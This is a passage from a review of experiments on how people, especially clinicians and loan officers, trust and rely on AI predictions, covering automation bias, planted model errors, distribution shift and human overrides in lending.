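Even people who see every outcome may be slow to revise their opinion of a model. In the experiment with one assistant for grammar, travel and picture questions, people's estimates of its accuracy changed by about half as much as Bayes' rule implies they should. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, reanalysed data from the same 240 participants and found that this average combines two kinds of response.

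Participants did not change their reported estimate after 67.3% of the assistant's 7,200 answers. When they did change it, their revisions were on average close to what Bayes' rule prescribed, with a slope of 0.95, where 1 would match the rule exactly. The slope across the classified data was 0.49. Participants therefore typically made substantial revisions after some answers rather than a small revision after each one.

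People were more likely to change their estimate of a model's accuracy when the result was further from what they had expected. For someone who thinks a model is right 90% of the time, a wrong answer is much more surprising than a right one. This is encouraging for cases where a trusted model starts to fail and users learn the outcomes, because the model's errors are the results most likely to make them revise their estimate.

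The distinction also matters when monitoring trust in a group. Average trust would describe most nurses on a ward fairly well if each nurse revised their opinion a little after every error. But if nurses usually keep the same opinion after an error and only occasionally change it sharply, the average could combine nurses who have adjusted to a change in the inputs or the model's quality with others who have not.

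The figure of 0.95 leaves out all the occasions when people reported no change. This selection raises the slope, so the figure is not evidence that people are nearly ideal learners. Biswas and colleagues also caution that people may report no change even when their belief has changed. Someone whose belief moves from 80% to 82% may still leave the slider at 80, and others may not move it because they are tired of answering the same question.

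People can also lose trust in a model without relying on it less. A clinician who lowers their estimate of a model's accuracy from 90% to 80% may still follow every prediction. This is the right choice if the clinician would be right only 75% of the time alone and can't tell which predictions are wrong. Unchanged reliance is evidence of slow learning only if the model has become bad enough that the person should rely on it less.

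### Flaws inserted into a chatbot's answers

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that continuously estimates how trustworthy it is and how much its user trusts it. They tested it with 15 people, some with relevant professional or graduate experience, who worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks using artificial data. Without the participants' knowledge, a researcher altered some of the prompts sent to the underlying language model so that its answers contained flaws.

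The system computed a user's trust mainly from whether they accepted or rejected each answer, and partly from their ratings. In 16 of the 25 cases in which the researcher recorded a decline in quality, the trust estimate did not change. In the other nine, it rose for some users and fell for others. When the system classified a user's trust as too high and displayed only a standard warning to check the answer, the estimate stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions.

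In the legal task, one participant with no legal training responded unevenly to flaws. The participant's estimated trust did not fall after the first flaw and rose to 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1 a step later, but it dropped to 0.65 after a second flaw.

These results are weak evidence that people overlook declining quality. The researcher decided how serious each flaw was, and nobody measured its effect on the quality of the answer, so a participant who ignored a minor flaw may have judged it correctly. The system also displayed its trust scores, which could have influenced the ratings used to calculate them. Its starting estimate of its trustworthiness, 0.925, came from a general knowledge test unrelated to the task. As a result, it classed every participant as trusting it too little before they had asked any questions. Ding and colleagues present their findings as describing the system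 rather than its users.

### What one session can show about months of use

When researchers create a shift artificially, they know when it happened, which cases it affected and what the right answers were. If they also assign people to groups at random, they can identify the cause of differences in the groups' behavior. In real deployment, a hospital that sees doctors overruling a model more often usually can't tell whether the patients, the model or the doctors have changed.

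Such experiments are most useful for studying how people first react, before they have seen many outcomes. They are much less useful for studying whether people eventually notice a shift, because short sessions provide too little evidence. Each participant in Liu and colleagues' study saw only ten cases of each kind. Even if participants had learned every outcome, the difference they observed in the ICPSR model's accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points by chance alone, more than the true difference of 13. With 500 cases of each kind, the standard deviation would be about 3 points, and a user who kept a record would be very unlikely to miss the decline.

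These experiments therefore don't show whether doctors or lenders would notice a decline over several months. More time might help them notice it, but people can also stop checking after months of good predictions, and a session of 20 or 30 cases gives that habit little time to form. Real changes are also often gradual. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their sharp cut-offs by age and length simplify differences that may in practice be continuous and hard to measure.

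How quickly outcomes arrive may matter more than how long people use a model. A radiologist who sees biopsy results within weeks could detect a decline in the model's accuracy while it is still affecting patients. A loan officer might process 500 applications after a change in the economy and still have almost no evidence of a decline, because most of the borrowers who will default have not yet done so.

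## Experiments with clinicians

Laypeople can rarely tell whether a model is wrong about a defendant or a stranger's date. Clinicians might catch more of a model's errors, because a radiologist can look at the scan and an intensive-care doctor can examine the patient. Most researchers who have tested this deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice for some patients. Their experiments show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but a real shift between training and deployment might produce different kinds of errors.

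### Mammograms with a good opening run

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the researchers presented as an AI system. Each rating was a BI-RADS category, a standard measure of how strongly a mammogram suggests cancer. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Share of mammograms rated correctly | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
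|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced radiologists** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Radiologists at all three experience levels showed it, though the very experienced ones were right about twice as often as the others when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions of a category that was too high.

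The ideal observer described earlier, who initially estimated a model's accuracy at 75%, would expect 93% after the opening run of ten correct suggestions. Accuracy then fell to 70% without any announcement. Hospital staff would be in a similar position if a model performed well for months and was then used on patients from a new clinic.

However, a real shift is often visible in the inputs, such as older patients or images from another scanner. Here the researchers changed only the suggestions, so the radiologists couldn't have detected the change from the mammograms alone. Every radiologist also saw the opening run, so the study can't show how much of the effect that run caused.

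The radiologists also gave the wrong category to about a fifth of the mammograms with correct suggestions. If the rates in the table apply to the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists rated 62% of them correctly, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. The first two groups would therefore have done better by following every suggestion, which would have given the correct category for 70% of the mammograms.

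According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with unaided reading, so it is unknown how the participants would have done without suggestions. The gap of up to 60 percentage points between results with correct and wrong suggestions therefore combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

### Whether experience protects clinicians

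A smaller experiment on brain scans had a similar result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans with and without a model's markings. On some scans, the model had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the model but only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings by three people.

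Those errors drew attention to a particular spot, which an expert could inspect and dismiss, but a missed finding gives the reader nothing to inspect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the model wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The readers also looked at these images less often and for less time. The wrong suggestions seem to have made them search less for the cancers the model had missed.

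Experience predicts less well who benefits from a model overall. The systematic review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found several studies in which less experienced readers gained more, but many had only one reader at a given experience level. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* used a much larger sample of 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays, and found that none of years of experience, specialist training or familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted who gained.

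These results can be compatible, because a junior reader may gain more from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice. Suppose correct advice raises a junior reader's accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. For a senior reader, the figures are 3 and 10. If 5% of the advice is wrong, the junior gains 7.5 points on average and the senior 2.4. If a shift raises the share of wrong advice to 30%, the junior loses 5 points on average and the senior 0.9, so a hospital's junior staff could benefit most from the advice before a shift and be harmed most after it.

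### Models that were wrong about particular patients

Researchers can also plant errors that follow a pattern. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

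Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone, then six with a model's predictions. The model was reasonably accurate for three of the six, and for the other three the researchers used models they had trained to be biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023), one of these biased models gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which areas of the X-ray had most influenced each prediction.

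Clinicians were right in 73.0% of their diagnoses when working alone. The table gives the change from that figure.

| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard model** | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| **Biased model** | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps for the age-biased model highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Sarah Jabbour told the medical magazine The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the explanations obvious on purpose and expected clinicians to notice the bias. Most of the errors that the biased predictions caused were diagnoses of conditions that patients did not have.

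With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.2, which is too wide to show that heatmaps are useless against bias. But if heatmaps had helped clinicians recognise a bad model, the gain should have been much larger than the 1.5 points seen with the standard model. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result with 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

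If the averages for predictions without heatmaps held in practice, a model would lower clinicians' overall accuracy once its predictions were biased for more than about 20% of patients. At that share, the 2.9-point gain from unbiased predictions and the 11.3-point loss from biased ones would roughly cancel out (2.9 × 80% ≈ 11.3 × 20%). A model biased only for very old patients could stay below that limit at one hospital and exceed it at another with an older population. This would be covariate shift, with no change in the model or in how clinicians use it.

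Jabbour and colleagues ran the study as an online survey in which each clinician saw only three biased predictions. Three are too few for a clinician to learn that a model errs on elderly patients. The study therefore tests whether clinicians can detect bias from an explanation, but provides little evidence about whether they would learn of it from experience.

### A model that failed on another hospital's X-rays

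In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model whose errors came from a real change of setting. They trained it to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder, and it performed well on test images from the same dataset. On 21 examinations chosen at random from a larger set from an Australian hospital, it was right 12 times (57%). With so few examinations, its true accuracy there could be from about 37% to 76%. For one patient with an injury, the model gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

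The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each viewed up to three examinations, first without AI help, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's diagnosis and confidence.

| Accuracy before and after seeing the model's diagnosis | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Students** | 44.3% → 57.3% | 59.0% → 49.4% |
| **Qualified radiographers** | 50.5% → 65.2% | 68.6% → 64.3% |

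Only the improvement with correct diagnoses was statistically significant. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the diagnosis 33% of the time, and qualified radiographers 19%. This is consistent with the mammography study, in which inexperienced readers lost more accuracy.

Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 61%, so a model that had failed outside its original dataset still helped. One reason is that participants did poorly alone, perhaps because many were viewing the X-rays on their phones. Another is that, before seeing advice, they were right more often on the examinations the model got wrong than on those it got right. As the formula for team error implies, even a weak model can help when it is right on cases that people often get wrong.

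Although participants never learned the correct answers, their average trust on a scale from 0 to 5 fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. This is some evidence that professionals notice a failing model without feedback. But 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating. The study also had no comparison group using a model that worked, so trust might have fallen after any first encounter with heatmaps.

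### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Clinicians can be much better at rejecting wrong advice when it is extreme and they know it could harm a patient. In one simulation, 38 intensive-care physicians each treated six fictional patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They could examine a mannequin, read its charts and question a nurse played by a researcher. They then chose doses of fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. After choosing, they saw what they believed was an AI system's recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with doses that were far too high or too low.

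The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including requests for another opinion, usually from a senior colleague, they stopped or escalated 92% of the unsafe recommendations. They wanted such help in 40% of cases before seeing unsafe advice, 57% after seeing it, and 36% after seeing safe advice. Junior physicians asked for help far more often than senior ones (65% against 25%), but about equal shares of both groups stopped or escalated the unsafe advice.

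Eye-tracking glasses showed that physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe. They did not look more at the explanation or go back to the patient's charts, so they seem to have recognised the dose as wrong without investigating why. The nurse then tried up to three times to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation, and two junior physicians accepted it.

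The errors in the simulation were easier to catch than those in the mammography study because the recommended doses were extreme, the physicians had already chosen their own, and the researchers told them that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. The researchers also asked directly whether the physician would stop the recommendation, which rarely happens on a busy ward. Physicians might be much less likely to notice a shift that moved doses slightly in the wrong direction.

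### Accepting part of a recommendation

A treatment recommendation often has several parts, and a clinician can follow only some of them. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, observed 24 intensive-care clinicians as they thought aloud about four real patients with sepsis. For three of the patients, the clinicians saw recommendations from the AI Clinician, a model that learned from past records which combinations of fluid and vasopressor were associated with lower mortality.

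Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout. Twelve did what the researchers call *negotiating*, weighing individual parts of a recommendation and following some of them. Of the 36 decisions these twelve made with the model's help, there were 14 in which they accepted its recommendation on fluids or on vasopressors but not on both, and 12 in which they considered the suggested doses, most often rejecting them. One clinician decided to start vasopressors as the model recommended, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Of the remaining five clinicians, some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and the others accepted at least part of every recommendation.

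Clinicians chose exactly what the model recommended about 42% of the time, compared with 33% when they could not see its advice. Explanations made the model seem more useful but did not noticeably change how often clinicians agreed with it. Measuring only agreement would therefore have missed most of the model's influence.

It is unknown whether this influence was good, because no one can establish the best treatment for an individual sepsis patient, and Sivaraman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the model departed from usual practice. Negotiation lets a clinician add what the model lacks, but it can also produce a combination of treatments that the model didn't recommend and the clinician wouldn't have chosen alone. If a model recommends less fluid because it also recommends more vasopressor, reducing the fluid without increasing the vasopressor could be worse than ignoring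 both recommendations.

### Whether reliance measures miss how clinicians work

Findings like these led some of the same researchers to argue, in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), that the usual measures of clinical AI are too narrow: trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the model's own task. People often rely on only part of an output. A model may also play a different role on the ward than in a study, for instance as an alert that arrives after the doctor has acted. Its task may be a small part of the clinician's goal, and it may be useful for something nobody measured, such as helping the clinician explain a decision to a patient.

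The first point is well supported. In the sepsis simulation, counting only acceptances and rejections would have missed the requests for senior help that raised the share of unsafe advice stopped or escalated from 83% to 92%. The evidence is also narrow, as the criticism suggests. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most used short-term measures of task performance, with few tied to patient outcomes. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

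The argument that a wrong diagnosis may do little harm is weaker. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that bad advice might still prompt a clinician to order a test or an early follow-up, which could improve the outcome. That could happen after a false alarm, though the patient would undergo an unnecessary test. It is unlikely when a model wrongly classifies a mammogram as clear, because the clinician then has less reason to look further.

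The criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt estimates of harm to patients, but a weaker reason to doubt that wrong advice changes clinicians' judgement. Dratsch and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians' answers with the correct ones, so their results don't depend on treating agreement with the advice as reliance on it. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure trust and reliance where those measures suit the task, but in studies that reproduce more of the clinician's work. For example, they suggest that radiologists write a report as they would for a real patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a diagnosis.

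### Good predictions that radiologists underuse

Clinicians can also fail to benefit from accurate predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied the information that professional radiologists received. Giving them a model's predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more of the patient's clinical context did. The researchers concluded that the predictions did not help on average because radiologists gave them too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of what the radiologists already knew. They reached the same conclusions in an August 2026 revision.

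These mistakes need different remedies. A radiologist who gives a prediction too little weight should trust it more. But more trust would worsen the double counting that Kong and colleagues describe, in which a person treats evidence they share with the model as new. This may be why average accuracy did not improve even though the predictions contained useful information.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases should be assigned either to a person or to the model, and few to a person with the model's help. That would avoid the problem of combining the evidence, but it requires knowing which cases the model handles better. After a shift, the division of cases may be wrong, and nobody would be reading the ones assigned to the model.

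### Trust after visible errors

The experiments with clinicians give little sign that they abandon a useful model after seeing it fail. This kind of underuse is still possible, since parents who read strange answers from a chatbot lost trust in it faster than those who read understandable mistakes.

In Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 fictional patient cases, each with a recommendation. The researchers used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to write the cases and recommendations, and a physician checked them. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. The first four were correct and the next two wrong. After accepting or rejecting each recommendation, participants learned whether it had been correct and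 gained or lost points.

The clinicians accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones, so they made the right choice 66% of the time. They rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the correct ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but often accepted recommendations they doubted.

Trust fell by an average of only 0.027 points from one patient to the next, or about half a point over the whole session, even though the system was wrong more often than right and everyone could see its errors. The decline appeared in only one of the two sets of patients. Participants may have judged each recommendation on its content and given less weight to the system's record.

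The study has several weaknesses. Nobody verified that the participants, recruited through a paid online panel, were licensed clinicians. The researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections, and nurses do not usually make diagnoses alone. Still, its result is close to that of the radiography study, in which trust fell by 0.7 points on a shorter scale. Other clinicians distrust a model from the start. Sivaraman and colleagues cite experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice regardless of its quality. This would look like a loss of trust to anyone who had not measured trust at the start.

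### Language models and agents

Language models can give a diagnosis with an argument for it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently missed much of what the model could offer, perhaps partly because they asked it different questions than the researchers did. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice from a model misled physicians who had received training in AI. Physicians may therefore gain little from a strong model's correct advice and still be misled by its errors.

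Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, studied an *agent*, a model that can use tools such as literature searches and clinical calculators. They compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, o3 without tools, and the older GPT-4o on 315 cases from examinations, textbooks and similar sources. Three physicians judged the results without being told which model produced them.

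The physicians preferred the agent's reasoning in 84% of cases. When they ranked the three final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them, they put the agent's first 49% of the time, that of o3 without tools 32% and GPT-4o's 19%. In one case, the agent was about to recommend adenosine for a racing heart. It then looked up the treatment guideline, found that the drug was dangerous for a patient with severe asthma, and changed its answer. A physician could follow each step and check the guideline.

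Yan and colleagues report that physicians sometimes relied too much on the agent's wrong answers. But they counted it as over-reliance whenever a physician ranked a wrong answer first of the three. If all three answers are wrong, one must still be ranked first, even if the physician would reject them all in practice. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which answers physicians would act on, though they are good evidence of which ones physicians prefer. An agent's searches may make it look more careful to a physician who does not check them. GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 are several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to that of current models, but the same problem can arise with newer ones.

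### Errors that outlast the advice

A hospital that discovers a shift may switch its model off. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether biased advice keeps affecting people after the advice stops. The participants were 169 psychology students in the first experiment and a total of 396 online volunteers in the other two, rather than clinicians.

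Participants diagnosed a fictional disease from images made up of dark and light cells. For about half of them, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light, and for the rest it was positive if it had more light cells than dark. A fictional AI system gave correct advice except on one kind of image, with a 40/60 split of colours, where it was always wrong. Anyone who looked carefully could see the errors.

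In the second experiment, people who had the system's help misclassified 35% of the 40/60 images, while people without it misclassified 6%. When the advice stopped, the first group's error rate fell to 18%, compared with 5% for the other group. In the third experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when the advice stopped. People who did the task alone first had an error rate of 7%, but it rose to 37% once the biased advice began, so practice did not protect them.

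Participants also showed the bias on images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the system had never classified. In the third experiment, people who had already used the system put an average of 3.7 of 5 such images in the category that its bias favoured, compared with 2.7 for those who had not yet used it. This suggests that some had learned a new rule from the system and weren't just slow to start examining the images again. Most knew the system made mistakes, and 81% of people in the third experiment reported noticing errors.

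A radiologist with years of practice has a firmer rule to return to than someone who learned about a fictional disease minutes earlier. Participants also did the unaided task immediately after the advice stopped, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts. The closest evidence from actual clinicians concerns lost skill. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over that period could explain the fall, and the study does not show that the doctors had copied the system's errors.

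### Planted errors and true shift

Of the main experiments, only the radiography study tested people on a true distribution shift.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong advice | True shift? |
|---|---|---|
| **Dratsch and colleagues** | Researchers planted it | No |
| **Jabbour and colleagues** | Models trained to be biased | No, but the errors followed a pattern |
| **Rainey and colleagues** | A real model on another hospital's images | Yes |
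| **Sepsis simulation** | Researchers planted it | No |
| **Sivaraman and colleagues (2023)** | A real model, with no known right answer | No |
| **Choudhury and colleagues** | Researchers planted it, using GPT-4 | No |
| **Yan and colleagues** | Real models' own mistakes | No |
| **Vicente and Matute** | Researchers planted it, with a fixed pattern | No |

Planted errors may be easier to catch than the errors a shift produces. Researchers who plant an error need to know the right answer, so they tend to use cases that a competent clinician could get right. After concept shift, the clinician's knowledge may be out of date as well. Planted errors are also frequent, making up 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography study, a third of the recommendations in the sepsis simulation and just over half of those that Choudhury and colleagues used. Clinicians who meet one error in fifty cases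 have less reason to stay alert.

A shift may be easier to notice in other respects, because the model's errors can cluster on patients from one clinic or images from one scanner. A clinician who learns the outcomes could then work out where the model fails. The radiography study couldn't test this because each participant saw at most three examinations and never found out which diagnoses were right.

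## Experiments and loan records in lending and investment

A doctor who doubts a model can often examine the patient again, but a loan officer has to judge whether someone will keep up payments over the coming months or years. Loan officers may also have reasons to overrule a model that are unrelated to its accuracy. Both differences affect what lending experiments can show about trust.

### Late and missing outcomes

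Lenders learn slowly whether a prediction was right, so an officer can approve hundreds of loans after a downturn before defaults show that the model's predictions are no longer accurate.

Other outcomes never arrive. As Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, people observe only the outcome of the option they chose. Here is a hypothetical lender with 1,000 applicants:

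| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 630 | 70 |
| **Rejected** | 170 | 130 |

The lender eventually finds out about the 70 bad loans, but not about the 170 good customers it turned away.

When lending conditions shift away from those in the training data, it is harder to detect that a model underrates borrowers than that it overrates them. If the model starts to overrate a group, the lender finds out when some of them default. If it starts to underrate them, officers who follow it reject the applicants, so the lender can discover the error only from loans that officers approved by overruling the model.

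Researchers can get around the delay by asking people to judge old loans with known outcomes. But a lender had approved each of those borrowers, so the loans reveal little about the kind of applicant that lenders reject.

### Reasons to overrule a correct model

Suppose a bank earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $5,000 when one defaults. It should lend only if the chance of default is below about 17%. A model predicts a 25% chance of default for one applicant, and the loan officer believes it. Approving the loan would lose the bank $500 on average. But the officer earns a $50 bonus for each approval and pays no penalty for defaults, so the officer approves the loan despite trusting the model's prediction.

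*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% higher profits than human underwriters, with 6.8% lower default rates. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the underwriters had an incentive to underprice loans to win customers and were worse at processing the data in complex cases. The experiment compared people with an algorithm on randomly assigned loans, so it does not show how either would perform if the economy changed.

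### Disagreeing at the right time

People can still improve on an accurate model if they overrule it in the right cases. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), evaluators decided on a loan application, saw an algorithm's recommendation, and then made a final decision. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and some in each group also saw the algorithm's rationale. The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone, and this held in all four conditions, according to the editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*.

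Tian Lu told ASU News, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a few cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes. The evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more who later defaulted, but too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more when their way of deciding differed more from its own, but this did not improve the results. It helped more to notice when the algorithm contradicted itself, for example by recommending rejection while listing mostly favourable factors. Seeing the rationale did not make evaluators disagree much more often, but it helped them choose better when to disagree. In Guo and colleagues' terms, it seems to have reduced discrimination loss more than it changed the level of reliance. According to Lu's research page, *To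 Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the rationale helped only evaluators with rich information and reduced the gain from working with the algorithm for those with limited information.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, found a narrower benefit at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators given both extensive information and explanations achieved a lower default rate than the machine. Neither alone enabled evaluators to improve on the machine's decisions. Lu and Zhang report that predictions also became more accurate, which matters because a lender can lower its default rate just by rejecting more people. Evaluators connected newly noticed details with others they had overlooked, and some of these connections could correct the machine's mistakes.

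Both experiments varied the information and explanations that evaluators received, not economic conditions. They therefore show how people use information to correct a model, but not how people respond to shift. A model's self-contradiction may also be a poor warning of shift. A model trained when interest rates were low could give a consistent explanation of why a borrower is safe and still be wrong after rates rise.

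### A slider for private information

Information is most useful when the model doesn't already have it. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested the value of such information in *Machine + Man*, a study of 428 lenders with close to 500,000 borrowers. The lenders were suppliers that sold to businesses on credit and used a platform called Credit2B. The platform's neural network estimated whether each customer would pay on time, then recommended a credit limit.

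At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the lenders received a slider that let them raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information. Lenders did not know they were in an experiment. Those with the slider moved further from the recommendations, by 18% more than the others over the same period. They shifted credit between customers but did not lend more overall.

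The lenders with the slider ended up with customers who paid more promptly and had better credit scores. The improvement came entirely from very obscure private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For other firms, including private ones with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference to credit risk. Suppliers may learn about obscure customers from frequent orders, personal contact and expected demand, none of which the model could easily observe. The better credit scores are weaker evidence than the prompt payments, because the platform's own model produced the scores.

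When several lenders competed for a customer, those with the slider took on more credit risk but also gained more future orders. Their decisions were worse by the model's target of on-time payment, but a supplier also wants sales, so accepting some late payments may have been sensible. A record of overruled recommendations would not show whether a lender doubted the model's prediction or had another goal.

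The researchers changed the tool, not the economic conditions, and compared the two groups over the same months, so any change that affected all lenders would largely cancel out. The experiment is good evidence that private information can improve on a model's recommendations, but it does not test how lenders respond to shift. It covered only October 2018 to February 2019, which Costello and colleagues acknowledge is too short to show long-run effects.

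### When loan officers add profit

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in China that had already adapted to new conditions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI model decided every application. Regulators then capped interest rates, at 24% for this company, so the company could no longer make up for high risk by charging more. Growing competition also pushed it towards a broader range of small businesses. It responded by hiring experienced loan officers to make the final decisions.

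The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns each application to an officer, who meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer then decides and records the reasons.

The researchers analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended rejecting about 61% of them. The officers' decisions earned an average of 13,153 yuan per loan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. However, the officers reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

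The average gain is less impressive than it looks. Officers approved credit limits averaging 161,846 yuan, 27% above the model's recommendations, but earned only 9% more profit. They also charged lower interest, averaging 14.5% against the model's 18.2%. To estimate profit under the model, Chen and colleagues assumed that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the model's terms as on the officer's. Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay the principal, partly because the company pursued debts forcefully. Under these conditions, lending more to the same person usually raises the calculated profit. To judge whether the gain was worthwhile, the company would need to know what else it could have done with the extra money.

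The differences between loans are more informative. The table below shows, for each circumstance, how much more or less profit officers added than on other loans.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in added profit, per 100 yuan lent |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer noted family support for the borrower** | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| **Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow** | 15.0% | +0.44 |
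| **Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower** | 34.3% | +0.22 |
| **Officer discussed the prospects of the business** | 14.1% | +0.22 |
| **Officer and borrower shared a hometown** | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| **Officer lagged behind colleagues in approvals** | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| **Employee handling the application was in a remote area** | 12.6% | −0.60 |
| **Borrower had loans from other institutions** | 38.3% | −1.47 |
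| **Officer asked for data the model had already used** | 17.6% | −0.48 |

Some of what the officers knew explained data the model already had. One noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model's data can show rising debt but may not include the reason for it. Another officer recorded that a borrower's son strongly supported the family business and might help to repay the loan. Such facts could be especially useful after a shift, when the same figure may no longer indicate what it did in the training data.

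These are correlations, and officers wrote the notes to justify their own decisions. An officer who wanted to lend more had a reason to write something favourable, and a larger loan usually added profit. The negative results can also be interpreted in more than one way. Chen and colleagues treat requests for data that the model had already used as a sign of *algorithm aversion*, an unwillingness to use an algorithm even when it would help, but an officer might also discover that something has changed by checking the inputs.

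Officers' pay also mattered. On July 1, 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on the number of loans they approved and the default rate of loans approved over the previous 12 months, giving the two measures equal weight. Before that, their evaluation did not explicitly include loan quality. After the change, information about family support and business prospects added more profit, and hometown ties and remote locations did less damage. But lagging behind colleagues and apparent signs of algorithm aversion did more damage. Fatigue, which the researchers inferred from busy hours and days around holidays, reduced the profit that officers added, but only in the second half of the year. The new pay rules may not explain all these differences, because at about the same time the company also separated the department that sought applicants from the one that approved loans.

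The study covers a change in incentives, but not a change in the economy that would test officers' trust in the model. The interest cap and the move to new customers came before the 2024 loans, and the analysis adjusts for differences between months. The study therefore shows how officers use private information, but not whether they handled those earlier changes better than the model would have.

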